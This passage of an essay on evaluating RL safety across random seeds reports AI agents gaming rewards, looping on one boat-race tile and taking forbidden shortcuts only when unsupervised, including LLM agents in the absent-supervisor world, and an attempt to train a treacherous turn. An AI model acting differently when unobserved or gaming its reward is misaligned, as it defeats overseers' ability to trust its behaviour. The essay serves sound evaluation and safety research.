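Tetteh and Fleming noticed the same problem in simulated driving. On their hardest setting, 28.6 per cent of episodes with their remedy had no safety cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent without it. They suggest that the remedy may have made some agents less active. On a racing track, where no agent completed even one stage of the route, safety costs were lower largely because the agents travelled shorter distances. Inactivity may not fully explain the driving result, though, because the average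 return on the hardest setting also improved, from −653 to −468.

#### A collapse that looks like a bad incentive

Leike and colleagues partly guard against mistaking incompetence for safety by including task performance in the safety score. An agent that does nothing can therefore score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. But a failure to learn can then look like unsafe behaviour.

Suppose that 14 of 15 agents in the off-switch world take the direct route and score 42. The other agent's policy collapses, so it wanders for 100 steps and scores −100. The average is 32.5. If all 15 agents had pressed the button that disables the off switch, the average would have been 38. An evaluator who saw only these two averages would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first group was the one disabling its off switch.

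This is a good reason to separate collapsed runs from the rest, as Leike and colleagues tried to do. An evaluator can do so without hiding anything by counting button presses separately from failures to reach the goal.

A late collapse can be just as misleading. An agent that walks into a lake because it has forgotten the danger may look as if it has discovered some benefit in doing so. Evaluators can determine whether there is one by calculating the reward for each route.

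#### A verdict that depends on the checkpoint

A DQN in the four-cell world switches between routes throughout training. Of its ten saved checkpoints, three take the gravel route, including the last. An evaluator who tests the last checkpoint passes the agent, but one who tests the checkpoint with the highest reward fails it, because crossing the flowers gives more reward.

An evaluator who chooses the checkpoint with the best safety score from each run would pass almost any agent that switches between safe and unsafe behaviour. If each checkpoint had an independent 30 per cent chance of taking the gravel, 97 per cent of runs would have at least one safe checkpoint among ten. The evaluator could truthfully report that nearly every run produced a safe agent, even though most of the checkpoints were unsafe.

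*A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) measures a DQN's greedy policy after 0, 150, 750 and 1,200 episodes, which is better than measuring it at a single checkpoint. In the simplest of the paper's three gridworlds, a score for how strongly the policy steers the agent away from a wall rises to its final value of 0.0994. However, the last two checkpoints are 450 episodes apart, long enough for an agent to lose a skill and learn it again.

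#### One average, two kinds of danger

In the absent-supervisor world, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether one is there. The shortcut earns a reward of 47 without a supervisor and 17 with one, because the supervisor imposes a penalty of 30. The safety score includes the penalty either way, so the shortcut's safety score is always 17. The long route's reward and safety score are both 41.

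The table compares two invented groups of 20 agents.

| Behaviour | Average safety score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents always take the shortcut, 15 never do | 35 | 38.75 |
| 10 agents take it only when unsupervised, 10 never do | 35 | 42.5 |

The two groups have identical safety scores, but an evaluator would need to respond to them differently. In the first group, the evaluator could find the five bad agents by running each agent for a few episodes, then discard them. In the second, twice as many agents are unsafe, and the evaluator would find none of them by testing with the supervisor present. The average reward differs between the groups, so it can at least alert the evaluator that they behave differently. Each run's scores with and without the supervisor would show how.

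### When better training would not help

Leike and colleagues had to tune both agents quite a lot before they earned high rewards. They still argue that the poor safety scores are "not the fault of the agents or the hyperparameters", since nobody designed these algorithms to solve such problems.

This is convincing when unsafe behaviour earns the most reward. In the side-effects world, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it, earns a reward of 45 and a safety score of 35. Pushing it sideways takes two more steps and earns 43 on both measures. A perfect learner would push the box into the corner every time, so more seeds and more stable training would only make the failure more consistent.

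The boat-race world is less clear-cut. The designers want the agent to sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn exactly as much by moving back and forth over one tile, and both Rainbow and A2C learned to do this. The reward favours neither strategy, so which one an agent learns depends on which it finds first and on errors in its estimates. Seeds and hyperparameters could therefore matter after all.

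The argument does not extend to the robustness problems, where an unsafe agent also loses reward and a better learner could improve on both safety and reward. Leike and colleagues point out that any agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem, whereas a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault.

Their whisky-and-gold world shows how much the algorithm can matter. Drinking a flask of whisky earns 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because its Q-learning target uses the value of the best next action, as if the drunk agent could walk straight to the gold. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow the SARSA update, which uses the action the agent actually takes, it learned to avoid the whisky.

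A hyperparameter could produce the same change. Leike and colleagues turned off Rainbow's multi-step returns because, with three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those returns include the rewards the agent actually received while staggering. An evaluator who tested Rainbow with and without this setting would reach opposite conclusions about whether it is safe in this environment.

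The argument also does not cover claims that a remedy works. Such a claim compares two training methods, and both may give unstable results. Nobody could have calculated from the reward function how much Tetteh and Fleming's reruns would differ.

### When a test finds nothing

A failure to produce unsafe behaviour is also hard to interpret. In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) tried to train agents to make a treacherous turn, which means cooperating while their supervisor can punish them and turning on the supervisor once they are strong enough. The study used PPO, so its results are not direct evidence about DQN.

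The agent in the main experiment moves around a small grid based on a Legend of Zelda game and earns hearts by collecting gems for a shopkeeper. Partway through an episode it can get a bow that never misses, which lets it kill the shopkeeper and take hearts from his machine. Michaël Trazzi, who built the original version, had found that a tabular Q-learning agent learns this strategy, but his agent had memorised one sequence of moves and failed badly if its starting position changed.

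Ashcraft and colleagues randomised the positions and adjusted the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper would earn more reward than collecting gems. PPO still did not learn to do it. Once the agent had learned to collect gems, it stopped exploring and kept collecting them.

This null result has at least three possible explanations:

- Betrayal may not have earned more reward in every version of the grid.
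- The network may have been unable to represent both behaviours and switch between them.
- The agent may never have tried betrayal often enough to learn that it paid.

A further experiment makes the second explanation unlikely by showing that the network could represent a treacherous turn. The team trained PPO in eight copies of the world at once. In four, the agent had no bow and earned rewards only for collecting gems. In the other four, it had the bow from the start and earned rewards only for taking hearts from the machine. The resulting agent behaved as intended in all 100 test episodes of each kind. When it received the bow partway through, it switched correctly in 88 per cent of episodes.

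The rewards are harder to rule out as an explanation. In a later variant, Ashcraft and colleagues restricted the starting positions to those where betrayal should earn more reward, which suggests that their earlier changes had not guaranteed this everywhere. Still, insufficient exploration seems the most likely explanation. If so, a different seed or longer exploration might have produced betrayal, and its absence is not evidence that the reward discourages it. They do not report how many training runs they tried, so it is hard to judge how rare a treacherous turn would have to be for them to miss it.

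Ashcraft and colleagues also trained agents in the absent-supervisor world, with the supervisor present half the time. The agents took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent and never when present. Ashcraft and colleagues regard this as behaviour they trained in deliberately, not as a true treacherous turn. But a supervisor who is present half the time is the standard setting in that world, and Leike and colleagues had described the same behaviour as something their agents learned. The two groups disagree only about what to call it. The agents learn to take the shortcut because it earns more reward and is easy to find.

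### Language models in the same gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* contains two sets of experiments that use seeds differently. In one, four large language models played all nine gridworlds without any training on them. The models were given the grid as text and a list of possible moves, but no description of the goal. Each model played 100 episodes per world, split across five seeds.

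Detailed tables give the results for each seed, but the seeds changed only the evaluation, not the models' weights. In the absent-supervisor world, the average safety scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini ranged from −3.4 to 7.7 across the five seeds. Individual episodes had a standard deviation of about 25, so chance alone would give averages of 20 episodes a standard deviation of between 5 and 6, more than the 3.9 observed. The tables help readers judge the precision of each average, but they cannot show whether a second model trained the same way would behave like the first.

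Comparing an agent's reward with its safety score can distinguish unsafe behaviour from incompetence. In the absent-supervisor world, the two differ only when the agent crosses the forbidden tile unsupervised, which lowers the safety score by 30 points. Dividing the average difference by 30 gives the average number of unsupervised crossings per episode.

| Model | Average reward | Average safety score | Unpunished crossings per episode |
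|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 0.49 |

The supervisor is absent in about half the episodes, so both models apparently took the shortcut almost every time they could do so without punishment. GPT-5-mini's safety score is 13 points higher because it is better at the task, or at avoiding the tile under supervision, not because it behaves any better when the supervisor is absent.

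A high score can also mislead. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3 out of a maximum of 42 in the off-switch world, but in its written reasoning it misidentified the interruption cell as an item to collect. When the interruption stopped it, it inferred that it had picked the item up. The behaviour was safe in that world, but it is no reason to expect the model to accept an interruption that it identifies correctly.

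In the other set of experiments, seeds did change the training. The team trained smaller Qwen models with GRPO in four of the worlds. Before training, the models scored poorly on both reward and safety. Afterwards, their rewards had risen well above their safety scores in the two specification problems. In the boat race, for example, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached a reward of about 22 by moving back and forth over one tile, but their safety scores were near 0.

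Training runs of the same model ended differently depending on the seed. With three seeds for the 7-billion-parameter model in the absent-supervisor world, two runs reached a reward of about 25 and a safety score of about 10, while the third stalled. In the island world, most models learned to walk into the water, because drowning quickly loses fewer points than wandering until the time limit. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, near the maximum. Other seeds did not reliably repeat this, so the team was cautious about attributing the result to the model's size. From a single run, they could have concluded either that the larger model solves the problem or that size makes no difference.

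## Reporting results across seeds

A report on the language models' training runs in the island world could give their average score, their best score or the number of agents that drowned. Readers would judge the training method differently depending on which one it gave.

### Four measures of spread and certainty

The table compares four measures for two hypothetical experiments, one with ten agents trained from different seeds and one with 100. The comparison assumes that the safety scores in both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20.

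| Measure | Question it answers | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How far does a typical run lie from the average? | 20 | 20 |
| Standard error | How far does the measured average typically lie from the true one? | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 95% confidence interval | Where does the true average plausibly lie? | ±14.3 | ±4.0 |
| Tolerance interval | Where do at least 90% of all possible runs lie, with 95% confidence? | ±56.8 | ±37.5 |

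The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends above and below the average across runs by the standard error times a factor from the t-distribution. The factor is 4.3 for three runs, 2.26 for ten and close to 1.96 for very many. If evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 per cent of their confidence intervals would contain the true average.

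As the number of runs grows, the width of the confidence interval approaches zero, while the tolerance interval settles at ±32.9, the range that contains 90 per cent of runs. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend confidence intervals for readers who care about the average and tolerance intervals for those who care how each agent behaves. They advise against reporting standard errors. A band of one standard error either side of the mean looks like a confidence interval, but with ten runs its confidence level is only about 66 per cent.

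It is often wrong to assume that scores across seeds are normally distributed. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 1,000 times on Mountain Car, a standard control task, most agents ended with a return near −450 and some with a return near −250. The average was about −425, which describes neither group. A tolerance interval based on the sorted scores avoids assumptions about the distribution, but it needs more runs. The range from the lowest to the highest score covers 90 per cent of possible runs with 95 per cent confidence only once there are 46 runs.

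### The reanalysis of Atari results

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much published comparisons depend on luck. They trained five methods for the Atari-100K benchmark 100 times each on all 26 games. They then repeatedly drew random subsets of 5 to 20 runs, the numbers used in the original papers, and recalculated the median score across the games each time.

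The medians varied widely. The method DER may be better than OTR, although the published medians rank OTR higher. The medians needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believe are enough. When Agarwal and colleagues artificially raised one method's scores, the median needed 25 runs to reliably show a 25 per cent improvement and 100 runs to show a 10 per cent improvement.

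The median is also biased in small samples. Suppose three games have true scores of 0, 0 and 10, and noise raises or lowers each of the first two by 1 with equal probability. The true median is 0, but the measured median is the higher of the two noisy scores, which averages 0.5. In the Atari data, the bias from using 5 runs instead of 100 equalled about 36 per cent of one method's lead over its nearest rival.

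The choice of checkpoint mattered even more. Most teams reported scores from the end of training, but the team behind the CURL method took a maximum over scores. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results rose far above those published for CURL.

They recommend three tools for experiments with few runs. The *stratified bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling:

1. For each game, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random and with replacement.
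2. Compute the overall score from the drawn values.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95 per cent interval.

With ten runs per game, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. With three runs they were too narrow.

The *interquartile mean* is the average of the middle half of the scores. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, so the evaluator drops the lowest 65 and the highest 65 and averages the other 130. The interquartile mean has much narrower confidence intervals than the median, which depends only on the order of the games and the scores of at most two of them.

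A *performance profile* shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold τ. For M games with N runs each,

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

where the last term is 1 if run n on game m scores above τ and 0 otherwise.

Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed other benchmarks, including Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Several methods reported as improvements had only a 50 to 70 per cent chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen Procgen game, and one had a 40 to 50 per cent chance.

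### Why an interquartile mean hides unsafe runs

The interquartile mean works well for comparing methods across many games. Two of the agents in the reanalysis scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, enough to distort an ordinary mean. Other games are so easy or so hard that they reveal little about any method.

In a single safety test, the interquartile mean removes the runs that matter most. If 5 of 20 agents walk into a lake, it drops all five and averages only agents that stayed out of the water. The scores of those five could fall from −55 to −1,000 without changing the result. Trimming the worst quarter of runs, as Leike and colleagues did in their gridworlds, causes the same problem.

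Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Cliff World, some agents stayed stuck in a corner for every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. The researchers object to dropping these runs as outliers because the failures are a property of the algorithm.

A performance profile includes the bad runs. If τ separates safe scores from unsafe ones, the height of the curve at τ is the share of safe runs. Pooling several environments can still hide unsafe behaviour in one of them. If every agent is unsafe in one of nine gridworlds and safe in the other eight, the pooled share of safe runs is 89 per cent, so a safety report needs a separate profile for each gridworld. Chan and colleagues use conditional value at risk, which also accounts for the worst runs because it is their average.

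### Counting unsafe runs

If a training method produces an unsafe agent with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs include no unsafe agent is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each training run has a 20 per cent chance of producing an unsafe agent, the probability that five runs all look safe is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. An evaluator needs 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one unsafe agent.

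The same formula gives an upper bound on p after a test that finds nothing. The bound is the value of p at which the chance of finding nothing falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all safe | One-sided 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate | Chance of this result if 20% of runs are unsafe | Chance of this result if 5% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% | 60% |
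| 14 | 19% | 4% | 49% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | Less than 0.001% | 5% |

If all n runs are safe, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the probability of an unsafe run is approximately 3/n when n is greater than about 20. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 299 runs, all of them safe.

PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, shows what can happen at the rates in the last column. About 5 per cent of DQN runs there do very badly, so a sample of ten runs includes none of them about 60 per cent of the time. Patterson and colleagues took one such sample and calculated confidence intervals for the average return by several methods. Four methods gave intervals that were too optimistic and excluded the average the team had estimated from 250 runs. A bootstrap couldn't have helped, because resampling ten good runs never produces a bad one. Only the sample Bernstein interval contained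 the 250-run average. It makes few assumptions but is very wide, and it needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

The bounds in the table assume that each run is an independent draw from the same training method. Twenty checkpoints from one run do not qualify, and neither do twenty restarts from one checkpoint. Runs that share a fixed dataset are independent only for claims about that dataset. The bounds also fail if the evaluator chooses which seeds to include after seeing the results.

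Reducing a run to a yes-or-no verdict can add noise. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) used A2C to train 30 pairs of agents in small mazes, with only one agent in each pair having a memory. He counted a task as acquired when the agent's success rate passed a threshold in two successive tests. Replaying the saved checkpoints with new random draws changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory, and evaluation noise made up an estimated 76 per cent of the variation in the verdict.

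Comparing agents by this verdict therefore takes more runs. Detecting a 10-point gap in final success rate between the two kinds of agent would take 11 pairs of runs, while detecting a 10-point gap in the share that acquired the task would take 93, or 46 if each checkpoint were tested three times. A safety verdict such as "unsafe if more than 5 per cent of episodes end in the lake" has the same weakness for agents near the threshold. A greedy agent in a world without randomness does not have this problem.

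### Choosing the number of runs

A comparison between two methods needs enough runs to detect a difference that matters. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two groups of five HalfCheetah runs, all from the same DDPG program. Two tests nevertheless found a significant difference between the groups. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564.

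The opposite error is to miss a real difference. To limit it, Colas and colleagues use *power analysis*. The evaluator first runs a small pilot to estimate the standard deviations, s₁ and s₂, and then chooses the difference δ that the experiment should be able to detect. For a one-sided test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection, each method needs about

$$n \approx (1.64 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{\delta^2}$$

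runs. In their example, two versions of DDPG averaged 3,523 and 4,905 in a pilot with five runs each, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. For a difference of 1,382, the formula gives nine runs. Their more exact calculation puts the chance of missing the difference at 51 per cent with five runs and 19 per cent with ten. They then used ten runs per version and found a clear difference (p = 0.0037).

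The difference seen in a pilot is a risky choice for δ, since luck may have inflated it. A better choice is the smallest difference that would change anyone's decision. The pilot's standard deviations are uncertain too. In one of the team's examples, 17 runs were needed, but if the pilot had underestimated the standard deviations by 40 per cent, the formula would have given seven. The team recommends at least 20 pilot runs and a main experiment larger than the formula requires.

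When the outcome is the share of runs that are unsafe, p, then p(1 − p) replaces the squared standard deviation. Detecting a fall from 40 to 20 per cent takes about 62 runs per method, and a fall from 10 to 5 per cent about 340. A comparison with five seeds can therefore detect only very large effects on how often agents are unsafe.

Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test to the bootstrap, which had a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent with five runs instead of the intended 5 per cent. Patterson and colleagues default to the bootstrap because it assumes less about the shape of the distribution. The two groups differ less in practice, since Colas and colleagues reject the bootstrap for fewer than 20 runs, and Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 before it worked in PuddleWorld.

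Pairing runs can reduce the number needed to compare two methods. If both methods face the same starting positions and random events, the evaluator can analyse the difference within each pair, which cancels out much of the random variation they share. Patterson and colleagues point out that this requires separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. With a single generator, initialising a larger network uses more random numbers, so the environment then starts in a different state.

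### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Choosing the best of several noisy results overstates performance, just as taking a maximum over noisy value estimates inflates the target in Q-learning. Suppose ten settings of a method are equally good, the standard deviation between runs is 20 points, and an evaluator computes the mean of three runs for each setting. The highest of the ten means will, on average, be about 18 points too high.

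Patterson and colleagues therefore describe a two-stage procedure. The evaluator tunes the method on one set of seeds, then retrains with the chosen setting on new seeds and reports only those results. This removes the inflation from the chosen setting's reported score, although the first stage may still have picked a setting that isn't the best. In a safety test, using separate seeds matters most when the evaluator tunes a remedy on its safety score.

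Seeds should not be tuned like hyperparameters. Keeping the best 5 of 30 runs that differ only in their seed raises the average by about 1.4 standard deviations. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of SAC on HalfCheetah, which came from five runs. Their own 30 runs gave a lower average and a wider range. The published code started training with 10,000 random moves that the paper had not mentioned, and adding these brought their average in line with the published one. When they also kept only the best five seeds, the range came much closer to the published one.

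This doesn't prove that the original team selected seeds, because the shaded ranges showed the minimum and maximum, which naturally lie closer together for five runs than for 30. The treatment of the rival method can also matter a lot. When Patterson and colleagues used better settings for DDPG, it matched and probably beat SAC when neither had the random moves.

Removing or replacing a run whose weights diverged is another form of selection. Patterson and colleagues list this as a common error because a diverged run is often just a bad result. Replacing it with a run from a new seed makes the method look more reliable than it is.

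### What researchers report in practice

In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* criticised papers for averaging fewer than five runs or only the best ones. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning papers usually used 3 to 10 runs, and that five or fewer had been common on Atari since the first DQN.

Two papers suggest that the problem persists, though they are only examples. *RoboSeed* (2026) audits the evidence behind several robot-control models, and none passes its check for complete evaluations from at least three training seeds. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) trains agents from eight seeds on two simple control tasks but calculates its intervals over episodes. The paper discloses this, so readers can see that the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

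Conference rules can encourage better reporting. Agarwal and colleagues mention that the checklist for NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, included a question about whether papers reported error bars. An author could answer yes with error bars over 1,000 episodes from a single agent, which don't show how results vary across seeds. A more useful question would be what varied between the results.

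### A minimum report

A safety claim about a training method needs at least the following:

- the return and safety score of every test run
- the number of unsafe runs, with an interval and a definition of "unsafe"
- the worst run and what happened in it
- the rule for choosing checkpoints, fixed before training
- every excluded or repeated run, with the reason
- the tuning seeds, kept separate from the test seeds

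Reveron-Fonseca's experiment is a good example to follow when planning runs. He listed every run in a plan before he had its results and excluded the three tuning seeds from all evaluations. He also held back 64 new mazes and opened them only after he had settled the analysis. Two runs stopped early for technical reasons, so he repeated both with the same seeds and kept the partial output.

The following experiment is invented. An evaluator wants to know whether an extra training penalty of 3 for stepping onto the flowers keeps DQN agents off them in the four-cell world. With the penalty, the gravel route's true Q-value is higher by 2. The table gives the final behaviour of all 40 agents, scored by the original reward and safety score.

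| Behaviour | Return | Safety score | Seeds without the penalty | Seeds with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the gravel | 47 | 47 | 103, 108, 111, 119 | The other 17 |
| Crosses the flowers | 48 | 38 | The other 15 | 107, 115 |
| Bumps into a wall for 100 moves | −100 | −100 | 106 | 112 |

The rest of the report fits in a second table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of unsafe | The greedy policy steps onto the flowers when it starts in A |
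| Tuning | Four penalty sizes, five runs each, seeds 1 to 5 |
| Test seeds | 101 to 120 for both methods, chosen before tuning |
| Checkpoint | The last one, after 200,000 steps |
| Unsafe runs without the penalty | 15 of 20 (75%), 95% interval 51% to 91% |
| Unsafe runs with the penalty | 2 of 20 (10%), 95% interval 1% to 32% |
| Worst run | −100 for both methods. Neither agent touched the flowers or reached the goal |
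| Exclusions | None. A power cut stopped seed 109 with the penalty, and the evaluator repeated it from the start with the same seed |

The two intervals are far apart, so the penalty clearly helps. But the results do not show that agents trained with the penalty are safe, because almost a third of them could still cross the flowers. The average safety score rises only from 32.9 to 38.8, partly because each group includes an agent that never learned the task. The interquartile mean rises from 38 to 47, the score of a perfectly safe group, even though two agents still cross the flowers.

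The evaluator also tested the nine checkpoints before the last one. Five of the 17 agents that finished on the gravel had crossed the flowers at at least one of these checkpoints. If an agent counts as unsafe when it is unsafe at any of the ten checkpoints, 7 of the 20 agents with the penalty are unsafe, with an interval from 15 to 59 per cent. Fixing the rule in advance stops the evaluator from choosing between counts of 2 and 7 after seeing both.

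### Objections to running many seeds

The obvious objection to running more seeds is the computation required. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. They consider 50 to 100 runs infeasible for most projects, so they developed tools for small samples. Patterson and colleagues are stricter. They argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat can't use it to draw conclusions about the species, and should study a question it has the resources to answer.

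Running a gridworld safety test across many seeds often takes only modest compute. Reveron-Fonseca completed his first 60 runs, with three further evaluations of every checkpoint, in about 6.5 hours on a laptop processor. A developer who can train a large language model only once can still make claims about that model, but has little basis for estimating how often the training method would produce an unsafe one.

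Another objection is that hyperparameters and environments may matter more than seeds, and they often do. In Leike and colleagues' whisky world, the use of multi-step returns mattered more. In Reveron-Fonseca's mazes, the choice of maze caused more variation than the seed. Estimating the gap between his two kinds of agent to within 5 points would take 21 seeds for a claim about a fixed set of 64 mazes, but 178 for a claim about new mazes. For the success rate of the agent without a memory, 64 mazes would be too few, however many seeds the evaluator ran.

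Running more seeds cannot correct a mistaken explanation. Reveron-Fonseca's agents with a memory beat those without by 25 points, leading on 29 of 30 seeds and tying on the other. Most of this advantage came from counting steps towards the time limit rather than from remembering the maze. When he gave a memory-free agent of the same size the current time step as an extra input, it came within 3.3 points of the agents with a memory on new mazes. An evaluator therefore has to divide computation between seeds, environments and control experiments. A short pilot helps to show where the variation comes from, but it takes several seeds to tell whether a difference came from a changed setting or a lucky run.

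Some questions need only one training run. Pranger and colleagues could prove which states were safe for one DQN without training another. If a fixed agent has no unsafe episodes in 1,000 independent tests, its unsafe rate under those test conditions is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. One training run that produces an unsafe agent is enough to disprove the claim that a method always produces safe ones. A favourable safety result for one agent no longer applies once the developer retrains it, even with the same code and settings.
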